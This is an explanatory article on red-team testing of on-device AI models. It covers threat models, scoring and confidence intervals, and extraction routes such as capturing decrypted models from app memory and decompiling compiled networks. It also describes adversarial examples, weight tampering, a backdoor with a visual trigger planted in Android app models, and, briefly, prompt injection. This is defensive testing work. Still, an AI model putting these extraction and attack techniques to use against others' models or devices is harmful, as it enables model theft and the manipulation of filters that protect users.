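# Adversarial security testing of on-device AI models, and how its findings are used to harden them

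## On-device models and what an attacker can reach

An on-device AI model is one that a phone, computer or household appliance stores and runs on its own hardware instead of a remote server. Phones use such models to filter messages, sort photos and listen for a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri", and newer phones also run language models. A local model keeps private data on the device, works without a connection and responds quickly. But every owner of the device also gets a copy of the model, including some who will want to attack it.

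Adversarial security testing means attacking the model under controlled conditions and measuring which attacks succeed. Developers use the results for hardening, meaning any change to the model, its file or the software around it that stops an attack or makes it harder to carry out.

### A text message on its way through a phone

iPhones carry a small model that sorts text messages. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, took it apart together with hundreds of other models that Apple ships inside its operating systems. A first model labels each message promotional or transactional (a delivery notice, say, or a bank alert), and a second model sorts the transactional ones into orders, reminders, finance and others. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, split any system of this kind into four layers: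 input handling, the model artifact, the runtime and hardware isolation.

Input handling comes first, because text must be converted into numbers before a model can process it. In the Indian-English version of the filter, software turns the text into embeddings, which are lists of 640 numbers that represent it. In a camera app, the same layer would resize the picture and rescale its pixel values. Anyone who can send the phone a message controls the input to this layer, including characters the recipient can't see.

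The model artifact is the file or bundle that holds a model's structure, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its input and output format. The Indian-English filter, for example, is a nine-layer network of 1.42 mebibytes, smaller than many phone photos.

The runtime is the software that loads the model file, sets memory aside for input and output, and sends the arithmetic to a processor. The processor may be the CPU, the graphics chip or a neural processing unit, a chip built for this kind of work (Apple's is the Neural Engine). Agyemang and colleagues found that an ordinary message took about 13 milliseconds to process on a virtual iPhone, nearly all of it on the CPU. The model outputs scores for the possible labels. The US-English version ships with a threshold of 0.85 in a separate file, and a message with a promotional score below that is treated as transactional.

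The fourth layer is where the computation runs. Most software on a phone runs under one operating system, and whoever controls that operating system can read the software's memory. Hardware isolates a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Arm's TrustZone, so that the main operating system cannot read the code and data inside it. A developer can run a model entirely inside a TEE, run it entirely outside, or split it between the two.

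Agyemang and colleagues report that Apple protects the message filter differently, by keeping its file on a sealed system volume. This part of storage is read-only while the phone runs, and the phone checks it at every start. The seal protects the file from changes but doesn't hide its contents, which the researchers could read from firmware images that Apple distributes publicly.

### What the attacker holds

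A cloud model runs on a server, so an outside attacker sees only the queries and answers. The provider can log queries, limit their number, and quickly replace the model. A developer who ships the model to the phone gives up most of that control. An attacker can copy the model out of an app or a firmware image, run it on a workstation as often as they like without the developer seeing the queries, and alter the copy to test how its behavior changes.

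How useful the copy is to an attacker depends on the mathematics of training and inference. A model has thousands to billions of weights, which determine how it computes an output from an input. Training sets their values. For each training example, the training software computes the loss, a single number that is large when the model's output is far from the right answer. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times. Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs, with the weights fixed.

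An attacker can use the same calculation to mislead the model. With the weights fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which small changes to a picture's pixels would raise the loss fastest, and so push the model towards a wrong answer. An input altered to produce a wrong output is called an adversarial example. An attacker who has the model file cannot compute these gradients straight away, because mobile runtimes normally support only inference. Huang and colleagues describe tools that rebuild a deployed model into a form that allows the gradients to be computed.

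Security researchers grade attacks by what the attacker knows:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's structure and weights.
- In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the public model from which the developer started. The attacker can then prepare the attack on that relative, which serves as a surrogate model, and transfer it to the target.
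- In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

An attacker may start with no inside knowledge of an on-device model and gain full knowledge by reverse-engineering its file, whereas a cloud service mostly limits outsiders to black-box attacks.

Having a copy of a model does not give an attacker control of someone else's phone. Huang and colleagues regard control over another user's inputs as a strong assumption, since users normally take their own photos and type their own text. That seems right for a camera app but much less so for a message filter, whose inputs come from strangers. An attacker who finds a message that fools their own copy of the filter can send it to another user.

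### Model files and quantization

Developers usually train a model in a large framework such as PyTorch and then convert it for the phone. Huang and colleagues name three common formats. LiteRT, Google's successor to TensorFlow Lite, is a runtime that uses .tflite files. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) present .tflite in *LiteRT* as a single-file format that works across Android, iOS, desktop computers and the web. Apple's Core ML framework uses .mlmodel files, and Apple also has a newer package format that keeps the architecture separate from the weights (Apple, *Updating a Model File to a Model Package*). ExecuTorch, which Meta developed to run PyTorch models on phones and other small devices, uses .pte files (Meta, 2025).

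In June 2026 Apple announced Core AI, which has its own .aimodel format. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) calls it the official successor to Core ML, with support for language models of up to 70 billion parameters. Apple's *Core AI* still recommends Core ML for decision trees and similar models, so testers will probably encounter both frameworks for some time.

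Running a model in these formats takes an attacker little guesswork. Google's beginner's example for LiteRT loads an image classifier, fills an input array of 3 × 224 × 224 numbers (three colour values for each pixel), runs the model and reads 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object. Anyone who has copied a .tflite file out of an app can follow the same steps. Apple, however, has not documented the compiled format that its devices execute, and Agyemang and colleagues had to write their own converter before they could load many of the models on a desktop computer.

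Conversion often includes quantization, which stores weights as low-precision numbers to save memory and computation. A common scheme replaces each 32-bit weight w with an 8-bit integer w_q:

w_q = clip(round(w/s + z))

Here s is the scale, the size of one step between neighbouring integers, and z is the zero point, the integer that stands for a weight of zero. "Round" takes the nearest integer, and "clip" forces the result into the range that 8 bits allow. Apple's *Quantization Overview* adds z after the rounding, which comes to the same thing because z is a whole number. To get a usable weight back, the runtime computes

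w ≈ s(w_q − z)

With s = 0.02 and z = 0, a weight of 0.371 divided by 0.02 gives 18.55, which the file stores as 19. Reading it back gives 0.02 × 19 = 0.38, an error of 0.009. For any weight within range, the error is at most half a step, or 0.01. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* sets z to 0 for weights and limits the integers to between −127 and 127, so the largest weight the file can represent at this scale is 2.54. A weight of 3 would be read back as 2.54, an error of 0.46. Storing weights this way introduces these errors but takes about a quarter of the space.

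Quantization compresses a model but doesn't protect it, although an 8-bit file can look scrambled to someone who expects ordinary decimals. Unlike encryption, it doesn't depend on a key that the reader lacks. The runtime needs s and z to run the model, so they ship with it. Rounding discards the original 0.371, but the phone computes with 0.38, so an attacker who reads 0.38 has exactly the model that users run. Agyemang and colleagues conclude that quantization reduces a file's size "but not readability". They recovered an 8-bit version of the Siri wake-word model, including its scale factors, from Apple's firmware.

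The rounding matters to testers because it gives the release build (the converted, compressed and packaged version that users receive) slightly different weights from the trained model. The two versions can label a borderline input differently, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. Testing the trained model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the release build.

### Red teaming and the families of attack

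Testers who play the attacker are often called a red team. The term dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In computer security, which later adopted the term, a red team tries to break into an organisation's network at that organisation's direction and reports back, while a blue team defends. AI developers now use the term for people who try to make a model fail or misbehave.

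Testing an on-device model involves both feeding it awkward inputs and doing ordinary software security work, such as opening files and monitoring memory. Outsiders can do it too. Agyemang and colleagues worked on their own devices and on public firmware, gave the models only synthetic or public inputs, and restored every system file they had altered.

Huang and colleagues sort the published attacks on phone models into five families: adversarial examples, backdoors, weight tampering, model theft and attacks on energy use or speed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, also covers membership inference, an attack on the privacy of the training data. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which Huang and colleagues list among the unresolved problems in research on phone models.

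| Family | Attacker's goal | Access needed | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Recover the structure, weights or behaviour | The artifact, the phone's memory during a run, or many queries | Confidentiality of the model |
| Adversarial examples | Get a wrong output from an altered input | Control of the input; a copy or surrogate helps | Integrity of the output |
| Weight tampering | Change behaviour by rewriting stored weights | Ability to write to the artifact | Integrity of the model |
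| Backdoor | Plant behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | Influence over training, conversion or the artifact, plus an input with the trigger | Integrity of the model |
| Energy and latency attacks | Drain the battery or slow the device | Influence over training data or inputs | Availability |
| Membership inference | Tell whether a record was in the training data | Model outputs; confidence scores or weights help | Privacy of the training data |
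| Prompt injection | Make a language model follow hidden instructions | Ability to place content that the model will process | Integrity, and often confidentiality |

Some surveys also list side channels, such as a chip's power use, and fault injection, which disturbs the hardware so that it makes errors. An attacker could use either to gain access or influence in pursuit of several of the goals in the table. Research is uneven across the families. By Tsiatsikas and colleagues' count, roughly a third of the attack papers deal with adversarial attacks and about a quarter with theft of intellectual property.

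Storing a model on the device changes some attacks far more than others. An attacker would have to break into the provider's servers to rewrite a cloud model's weights, but a phone model's weights are in a file on a device the attacker may own. Prompt injection changes less, since a malicious web page can reach a language model wherever it runs.

### One file on many phones

Google's *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms* reports that LiteRT is used in more than 100,000 applications and reaches billions of users, and Meta says billions of people use the ExecuTorch features in its apps. These figures cover a whole runtime, or many features together. A flaw in the runtime could reach all of those users, but a flaw in one model reaches only the devices that carry it. A single product name can also cover several models. Apple's message filter, for example, uses a different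 kind of network for US English than for Indian English. Google Messages has a scam detector in more than 20 countries, but according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, it uses the company's on-device Gemini model only on recent high-end phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Within those limits, the copies are often identical. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 model files from iPad firmware with their iPhone counterparts, and all of them matched byte for byte. They point out that a defect in such a file carries over to every platform that shares it. A defect can also last for years. Of six message-filter files on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, four were identical to files on a test device running iOS 26.1. An attacker could search for a working attack on an old second-hand phone, then use it against new ones without repeating the search.

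Fixing a weakness in a model takes longer on phones than on a server. A cloud provider that learns of a weakness replaces the model on its own machines. Apple delivers some models as separate downloads, but those on the sealed system volume change only with the operating system. A fix for one of those models reaches each phone when its owner installs the update, and a phone too old to receive updates keeps the weakness permanently.

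## How a controlled attack test is set up and scored

Testers begin a controlled attack test by writing down what they want to protect, who might attack it and which attacks to try. They do this first because a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the simulated attacker wanted and could access. They then set up a contained environment, define what will count as success, run the model on ordinary inputs, run it again under attack, restore whatever they changed and report the results.

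Agyemang and colleagues' study of Apple's Core ML models is a good worked example because it describes its methods in enough detail to show where those methods fall short.

### The asset and the attacker

The asset is whatever an attack would damage. For a message filter, it could be the secrecy of the weights, the correctness of the labels or the phone's battery life. Someone who copies the filter out of a firmware image has destroyed the secrecy of its weights but hasn't yet changed any message's label.

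The threat model states what the simulated attacker wants, knows and can reach. Huang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adversary by the part of the system they touch:

- An input-level adversary controls the data that the model receives, and leaves the model and the phone's software alone.
- A model-level adversary gets at the model file, to copy it or rewrite it, and doesn't need to control anyone's inputs.
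- An execution-level adversary watches or interferes with the model while it runs, for instance by reading a decrypted copy from memory.

How realistic each type of attack is depends largely on who owns the phone. Huang and colleagues consider model-level attacks often more practical, since attackers can work on their own installation. Execution-level attacks are practical on a phone that the attacker owns and has fitted with monitoring tools, but much harder on a stranger's. They rate input-level attacks as less practical, a rating that applies better to a camera app than to a message filter.

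They conclude that access to a model does not by itself make an attack practical. An attacker who has computed a picture that reliably fools their own copy of a model still has to get it in front of the victim's camera. An attacker who wants to rewrite weights must find the few that matter among many interdependent ones, and change them without spoiling the model's ordinary behaviour. A copied model file may be unusable because it has custom encryption or an unfamiliar format. Altering a model to drain the battery may work only on chips that save energy by skipping zeros.

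The argument is persuasive for attacks on other people, and it means testers should either test the delivery of the attack as well or state that they tested only the model. It is less persuasive for theft, because an attacker who wants only the model succeeds once they have a usable copy.

Agyemang and colleagues define their attackers by the privileges that Apple's software grants or denies:

| Attacker | What they can do | Limit |
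|---|---|---|
| Remote sender | Send texts, emails or media that a system model will process | Supplies content only |
| Sandboxed app (an ordinary app, which the system confines to its own files and permitted functions) | Load models from files it can read; pass inputs to system models through public interfaces | Cannot write to the Messages database or change system files |
| Local root (administrator control of a running, standard phone) | Read every model file; write to unsealed storage | Cannot make the sealed system volume writable |
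| Jailbroken device (the attacker also controls how the phone starts up) | Suspend the seal; keep changes after a restart | Must first break the phone's start-up protections |

Labels like these help keep readers from applying a result to attackers the test didn't cover. The team's weight-editing tests needed a jailbroken device, for example, so they don't show what a stranger could do with a text message. The labels are also less reliable when the test conditions differ from the attacker's. The team found that loading one of Apple's models crashes the program that loads it, and they list this among the things a sandboxed app could do. But they ran the test outside the sandbox, and they acknowledge that they only inferred that a sandboxed app could cause the same crash.

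A threat model also records what the testers left out. Agyemang and colleagues assumed that Apple's firmware and signed downloads were authentic, and excluded compromised conversion tools, intercepted downloads and malicious insiders. Their study therefore can't rule out a backdoor planted before Apple shipped the model.

### Choosing the attacks

Two public catalogues help testers avoid trying only the attacks they already know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to establish "a common language" for the field. The March 2025 edition is current; NIST corrected the file that April and flagged a further error in June. According to the OECD's catalogue entry on the taxonomy, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), it covers the type of machine learning, the stage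 of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

A tester can use those headings as a worksheet, with one line for each kind of attack, to see which tests have been skipped. For the message filter, one line might describe an attacker who acts after release, can send texts, has a copy of the model and wants an advertisement to pass as a bank alert. The tester would use crafted inputs to test for this attack. An attack at the training stage would be data poisoning, which is worth testing if outsiders can influence the training data. If the attacker wants to learn whose messages were in the training set, the tester needs a privacy test.

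MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue of what attackers do at each step. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points in an operation, such as gaining access to a model or preparing an attack. MITRE tags many techniques with the kinds of AI system they apply to. It tags crafting adversarial data for predictive AI and prompt injection for generative and agentic AI, so someone testing a simple message classifier can leave out prompt injection.

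MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. According to its *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "Demonstrated" ones have worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" ones have appeared in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users set priorities by these ratings.

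A team that tested an on-device model only against techniques MITRE rates as Realized would miss those that become easier when the developer ships the model to the attacker. In the July release, MITRE rates the manual alteration of inputs as Realized, but gives only a Demonstrated rating to full access to a model, to adversarial examples optimised with that access, and to checking an attack on an offline copy. MITRE notes that an attacker "may verify the attack once but use it against many edge devices".

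The catalogue also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project, and MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so a test report should name the release it used. MITRE is also developing playbooks for simulating attacks. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, but a team testing a phone model will probably have to write its own.

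Listing the steps of an attack can reveal a gap in how it was tested, as one ATLAS case study shows. Researchers took models out of Android apps, added a hidden response to a visual trigger and put the altered models back. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records 54 vulnerable apps. MITRE breaks the attack into ten steps. The researchers checked that the altered app ran without crashing and that the trigger worked. For the step in which a victim installs the altered app, MITRE notes only that in practice the attacker would have to interfere with how the app reaches users (a supply-chain compromise), which is the kind of obstacle Huang and colleagues have in mind.

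### A contained environment

Containment keeps an attack test from harming other people and limits the damage if the test itself fails. Agyemang and colleagues edited model weights on a virtual iPhone, a program that imitates a phone with eight processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The team owned the virtual phone and could jailbreak it without touching anyone's real device. It reached the network only through address translation on the host computer, which normally prevents outside machines from opening connections to it.

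The team also ran every prediction in a subprocess, a separate program with its own memory and a time limit. If a model crashes or hangs, the operating system ends that subprocess and the campaign continues. The precaution was sensible because seven model files crashed the compiler while the team was converting Apple's models for desktop use.

A test environment may behave differently from a customer's phone. Agyemang and colleagues warn that measurements from the virtual device may differ in size from those on real hardware. They ran the 155 models they converted in a desktop version of Apple's software and assumed that its outputs match the phone's. For the US-English message filter, they couldn't find the component that turns text into numbers, so their results are for Apple's network with a substitute they built.

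Testers can reduce this problem by repeating their most important successful attacks on a production device. The team reproduced the loading crash on an ordinary iPad Pro in all four attempts.

### Baseline, attack and restoration

Testers set the success criterion before the first run, such as "the filter labels a promotional message transactional". If they choose it afterwards, they can pick whichever definition makes the attack, or the defence, look best.

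The baseline run feeds the model unaltered inputs and records its outputs. Without it, testers can attribute failures to an attack that the model already had. When the team gave Apple's message filters ten undisguised phishing messages, the filters labelled eight or nine of them transactional. An attack that got nine of the ten labelled transactional would have added at most one error.

For the attack run, testers alter the same inputs and compare the new outputs with the old. Agyemang and colleagues used 32 types of text alteration, grouped into 14 families, including misspellings, swapped synonyms and look-alike characters. For models that take tables of numbers, they deleted values, added random noise, multiplied everything by a constant or substituted extreme values. For each scored call, the software stored the original output, the output under attack, the distance between them and whether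 the predicted class had changed.

The campaign produced 82,092 records across 221 model paths. A path is the location of one file, so the same model on an iPhone and an iPad counts twice. Of the records, 82,085 are individual predictions and seven are summaries. The team could compare outputs before and after attack for 77,396 predictions, about 94%. Nearly all the rest came from two groups of models for which the software recorded no output. Publishing this breakdown matters because testers can raise or lower a success rate by dropping failed runs from the total without saying so.

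The team ran the same set of attacks twice, about four weeks apart. Attacks with no random element gave the same results on models tested in both runs. For attacks that drew fresh random alterations, results differed between identical copies of one message filter in 11 to 16 of 1,422 records, or about 1%. Differences of that size between two versions of a model could therefore be due to chance alone.

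After any test that changes files, testers restore the originals. Agyemang and colleagues replaced each edited weight file with an untouched copy, then checked the restored file against the original using SHA-256, a hash function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. In practice, changing even one bit of a file changes its fingerprint, so matching fingerprints show that the two files are identical. They also restarted the device and confirmed that the model made its original predictions again. Without these checks, a tester may run the next attack on a model still altered by the previous one.

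The report should let someone else repeat the test. It should include the exact model versions, the threat model, the attacks and their limits, the raw counts and any conflicting results. Agyemang and colleagues published their records and test software but left out Apple's weights. They also reported two conflicting results that they couldn't reconcile. In one test of a code-completion model, changing a single token (a word or fragment of code) changed the model's first suggestion in 18 of 21 tries, but in a cross-check that built the inputs differently, the first suggestion never changed. Someone who read only the first result would think the model far more fragile than the evidence shows.

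### What the scores measure

Testers use two main scores:

attack success rate = attempts that meet the success criterion ÷ all attempts

flip rate = inputs whose predicted class changes ÷ all inputs tested

The flip rate can differ a good deal from the attacker's success rate. An advertiser wants promotional messages to pass as transactional. If an attack also turns bank alerts into promotions, those changes raise the flip rate without helping the advertiser. A flip can also correct a mistake. One of Apple's Brazilian-Portuguese filters classified only 11 of 20 messages correctly before any attack, so an attack that flipped the nine wrong labels would have improved it. Testers can avoid counting such corrections as successful attacks by attacking only inputs that the model already classifies correctly.

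Test reports should include clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right, alongside either score. A filter that labels every message transactional has a flip rate of zero but is useless. If developers report only that a change lowered a model's flip rate, readers can't tell whether the model became more resistant to attack or just less responsive to its input.

A perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may alter an input. For pictures, testers often cap the change to every colour value:

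|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here xᵢ is an original value, x′ᵢ is the altered one and ε is the cap. With ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. For text, the budget might be the share of characters that the attacker may replace. When Agyemang and colleagues replaced every Latin letter with a Cyrillic lookalike, they flipped half the labels of two message filters. When they replaced 30%, they flipped between 10% and 35% of the labels, depending on the model and copy.

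An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a limit on how much the attack may change the input. The team got a 100% flip rate on a model that detects musical pitch by feeding it extreme values, which shows that the model handles bad data poorly but not that an attacker could deliver such data unnoticed. Other figures in the study may be too low because the attacks the team describes are fixed alterations, whereas an attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to search for the most damaging change within the same limit.

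A query budget limits how many times the attacker may run the model. It makes sense for a cloud service, but nobody counts the queries an attacker runs on their own copy of an on-device model, so a budget of 1,000 queries would make the defence look stronger than it is. Computing time is a more realistic limit for that attacker. A query budget still suits an attack that has to go through another person's phone.

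Testers must also choose between average and worst-case scores. Suppose one attack fools the filter on ten of 20 messages, and another fools it on six, two of which are among those ten. The average success rate is 40%, and the stronger attack alone scores 50%. But an attacker who can try both on their own copy of the filter and send whichever works succeeds on 14 messages, or 70%. For on-device models, this worst-case score is usually the one that matters most.

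When testers try dozens of attacks on a few inputs and report the highest score as the worst case, that score probably reflects luck as well as the attack's strength. One of the 100% results in the Core ML study, for example, comes from groups with a single probe each. Testers can check a high score by rerunning the attack on new inputs.

### How much a small test can prove

The best-known figure in the Core ML study, 65%, comes from a test of 20 messages. When the team inserted zero-width spaces, characters that take up no room on screen, the Indian-English filter changed its label on 13 of them. Another 20 messages could easily have given 50% or 80%.

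A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works reasonably well for small samples. For a success rate p in n tries, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20, the interval is (0.746 ± 0.230) ÷ 1.192, or about 43% to 82%. If testers drew many random samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A test with 76 successes in 100 tries gives an interval of about 67% to 83%, less than half as wide as the first.

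When an attack never succeeds in testing, testers can calculate how high its true success rate could plausibly be. If the rate is r, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives roughly the same answer. After 20 failures in a row, the true rate could still be nearly 14%, so a clean result on a 20-message benchmark is weak evidence of safety.

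This arithmetic assumes the tries are independent. Agyemang and colleagues ran the zero-width attack on three identical copies of the Indian-English filter and, as expected, got identical results. Counting all three runs as 39 successes in 60 tries would narrow the interval to about 52% to 76% without adding any information. The same caution applies to the 82,092 records, which include many alterations of the same inputs and many copies of the same models.

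The inputs must also resemble a random sample of the messages that matter. The team states that its percentages are exact for its 20 messages and are "not population estimates". An interval of 43% to 82% therefore shows how uncertain a result from 20 messages would be even if they were a fair sample. It doesn't correct for differences between the benchmark and people's real messages.

A confidence interval estimates how often the same attack would succeed on more inputs of the same kind, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes method. Attackers look for a method that works rather than picking one at random from the tester's list, and they may design it around the defence (an adaptive attack). If 300 messages with zero-width spaces all fail to fool a filter, the 1% upper bound applies only to zero-width spaces, and the success rate with Cyrillic lookalikes could still be 50%.

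## Testing whether the model can be copied off the device

It makes sense to test extraction first, because the result determines how much access to give the simulated attacker in every later test. With a full copy of the model, an attacker can use white-box attacks instead of black-box ones. Nayan, Guo and colleagues note in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024) that even a fragment or close imitation of the model gives grey-box access.

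An attempt to copy the model may yield its architecture (the layers and how they connect), its weights, or a working copy that the attacker can run but not read. Testers should report which of these they obtained and how they checked. The best check is to run the copy and the original on the same inputs and compare the outputs, because a copied file may be incomplete or still encrypted.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where it often fails |
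|---|---|---|---|
| Static extraction | An app package or firmware image | Architecture and weights | Encrypted files, undocumented formats |
| In-memory extraction | An app running on the tester's own phone | Architecture and weights, or a working copy inside the app | Apps that resist monitoring or won't start the model |
| Decompilation | A program with the model compiled into it | Architecture and weights, less exact if quantized | Deliberately obscured code |
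| Side-channel extraction | Measurements of power use or cache activity | Often only the architecture | Attacks that other researchers cannot repeat |

### Finding the file in the package

An Android app comes as a compressed package that anyone can unpack. A tester searches it for files that look like models and tries to open them with ordinary tools. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) automated this search across 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their software looked for traces of machine-learning frameworks in each app's code, then for files with likely names or locations. It couldn't rely on standard file extensions, because many developers used generic ones such as .bin.

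To find out which models were encrypted, the team measured each file's entropy, which shows how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. H reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Encrypted data looks random and scores very close to 8, while the unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The team set the threshold at 7.99 and used file types to rule out compressed files, which also score high.

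The study found 1,468 apps with on-device models, of which 602 (41%) left the models unencrypted. The share was 74% on Google Play and 34% in the larger Chinese store. It was also higher among individual models than among apps, with 4,254 of 6,522 models (65%) unencrypted, although the paper reports 77%.

The 41% includes apps whose files are hard to read for reasons other than encryption. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) counted these separately in 1,511 popular Google Play apps from September 2021. It found 401 apps with models in standard readable formats, 85 with encrypted models, and 1,025 with custom formats that common tools couldn't parse. So a tester who finds an unencrypted model may still have to work out how to read it.

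Agyemang and colleagues examined 1,137 Apple model artifacts from firmware images and devices, and found readable weights in 368 (32%). They counted copies of the same model on different platforms separately.

Part of the count depends on a rough test. The team's scanner sampled up to 64 KiB from each block of weights and read the bytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers. It accepted the block if at least 95% of the numbers were finite and their spread was plausible. A run of identical numbers also passes, and 43 of the 281 accepted blocks passed only on such samples. Those 43 blocks hold just over half of the 370 MiB that the team reports as readable.

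The other 769 artifacts may be unprotected. The scanner found no encryption in any format it recognised, and the team needed format-specific software to read some of the weights the scanner couldn't identify. The team regards 368 as a lower bound, which seems reasonable for the number of readable files but less so for the amount of data in them.

Reading the weights is also easier than getting the model to run. The team tried to load 855 compiled bundles on a desktop computer. Their converter could handle only the 166 that contained a text description of the network in Apple's Model Intermediate Language. It recovered this text and the weights, renamed operations to suit Apple's public tools, and repackaged the result. After conversion, 155 of the 166 (93%) loaded and made predictions, which is 18% of all 855. Most of the rest needed no conversion, since 566 worked through Apple's native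 runtime.

### Capturing the model in memory

Encrypting a model protects it in storage, but ordinary runtimes can only compute with unencrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt the model before using it. A tester who controls the phone can add monitoring code to the running app and copy the decrypted model from memory.

Sun and colleagues built a tool that watched for large blocks of memory that an app was about to release. By that point the app had loaded and decrypted the whole model, and usually hadn't erased it. This method alone captured 12 of the 15 models the team lists. One lending app encrypted its models individually, bundled them and encrypted the bundle again, but the team still found the decrypted models in memory.

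The paper's headline figure is that models could be extracted from 66% of protected apps, but the underlying counts are small. The team chose 82 apps and could start the machine-learning feature in only 29. They extracted models from 18 of those, or 62%. The 95% Wilson interval is about 44% to 77%, but it assumes a random sample, and the team chose most of the apps for variety and for the popularity of their models.

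The success rate across all 82 apps is only 22%. That figure probably understates the risk, because some of the failures had nothing to do with security. Several lending and banking apps, for instance, required a local phone number or bank account before running the model, and a local customer trying to steal it would already have both.

The team checked captured models in familiar formats by opening the files with standard software and inspecting their structure, but for unknown formats they accepted a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file as a successful capture. Three of the 15 listed models have unknown formats, so a tester would want stronger proof that those copies work.

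Ren and colleagues' tool, DeMistify, leaves the model inside the app instead. Android apps usually run models in a library of compiled code, which the rest of the app calls through a small number of functions. DeMistify traces the calls back from that library, works out which functions the app must call and in what order, and then makes the installed app run them on an input the tester has chosen. The app performs any licence check, decrypts the model and interprets its format. The tester gets a working copy with unlimited queries, but doesn't recover the weights.

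DeMistify produced correct results in 1,250 of the 1,511 apps, or 82.73%. This is a share of apps, though *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a share of models. It also excludes apps that Ren and colleagues had already removed because they crashed, contained garbled code or had no relevant feature. The 1,250 apps are 57% of the 2,207 candidates they started with.

The method worked on 92% of apps with custom formats, 68% of those with readable standard formats and 45% of those with encrypted models. A custom format can hardly make a model easier to steal, so other differences between the apps probably explain part of the gaps. But encryption does seem to have made extraction difficult, since the tool failed on 47 of the 85 apps that used it. In the other apps, failures had more ordinary causes, such as incomplete analysis of the app's code or the lack of a suitable input.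 One app, for example, needed a heart recording that the researchers couldn't supply.

A working copy helps an attacker even if the weights remain hidden. Ren and colleagues ran one app's smile detector on thousands of photographs of faces and used its outputs to train a surrogate model. They then created adversarial examples using the surrogate and tried them on the original. The share that fooled the original rose from 11% when the surrogate was trained on 3,000 photographs to 42% when it was trained on 24,000.

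### Decompiling a model built into program code

Some developers use a deep-learning compiler to translate the network into machine code for a particular processor, so they ship no separate model file. The compiled program contains functions for the network's operations, such as convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. A tester who searches for a .tflite file will find nothing, but can reconstruct the network by decompiling the program.

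NeuroDeX starts with a general-purpose decompiler, which turns the machine code into something closer to readable source code. It then identifies the operation that each function performs, partly from the sizes of its inputs and outputs and partly by asking a large language model to interpret the code. Next it recovers the settings of each operation. For a convolution, the height of the output depends on the height of the input, the grid size K, the padding P (rows added at each edge) and the stride S (how far the grid moves each time):

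output height = ⌊(input height + 2P − K) ÷ S⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the code shows an input 224 pixels high, an output 112 high and a grid of 7. A stride of 1 cannot work, because even without padding the output would be 218 high. With a stride of 2 and padding of 3, the formula gives ⌊223 ÷ 2⌋ + 1 = 112, which matches the code. NeuroDeX tries small values of stride and padding in order until it finds a match.

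Finally, NeuroDeX runs the program once on any valid input and records the memory addresses that each function reads and writes. If one function reads what another has just written, the two operations are connected. NeuroDeX also copies the weights from memory and rebuilds the network in PyTorch, where an attacker can compute gradients.

Li and colleagues tested their decompiler on 96 programs compiled from 12 common networks. For the 88 programs without quantization, the rebuilt models gave essentially the same outputs as the originals after the team fixed some errors, a few of them by hand. Ten of these programs were for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind found in most phones. An earlier decompiler, BTD, handled only the x86 processors common in PCs, and its published accuracy was probably too high. Li and colleagues found that about 58% of its training data for one compiler also appeared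 in its test set. After they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it correctly identified 55% to 80% of operations on average, depending on the compiler and version.

Quantization made copying harder here than it does with an ordinary model file. A .tflite file includes its scale factors, but a compiler may merge them with other multiplications in the code. NeuroDeX had to estimate some of the missing factors by querying the program and training on its outputs. Across eight quantized programs, the rebuilt model's first choice matched the original's 72% of the time on average, and the worst result was about 26%. These copies were poor compared with those of the other 88 programs, but a network with the same structure, trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images, matched at most 0.6% of the time.

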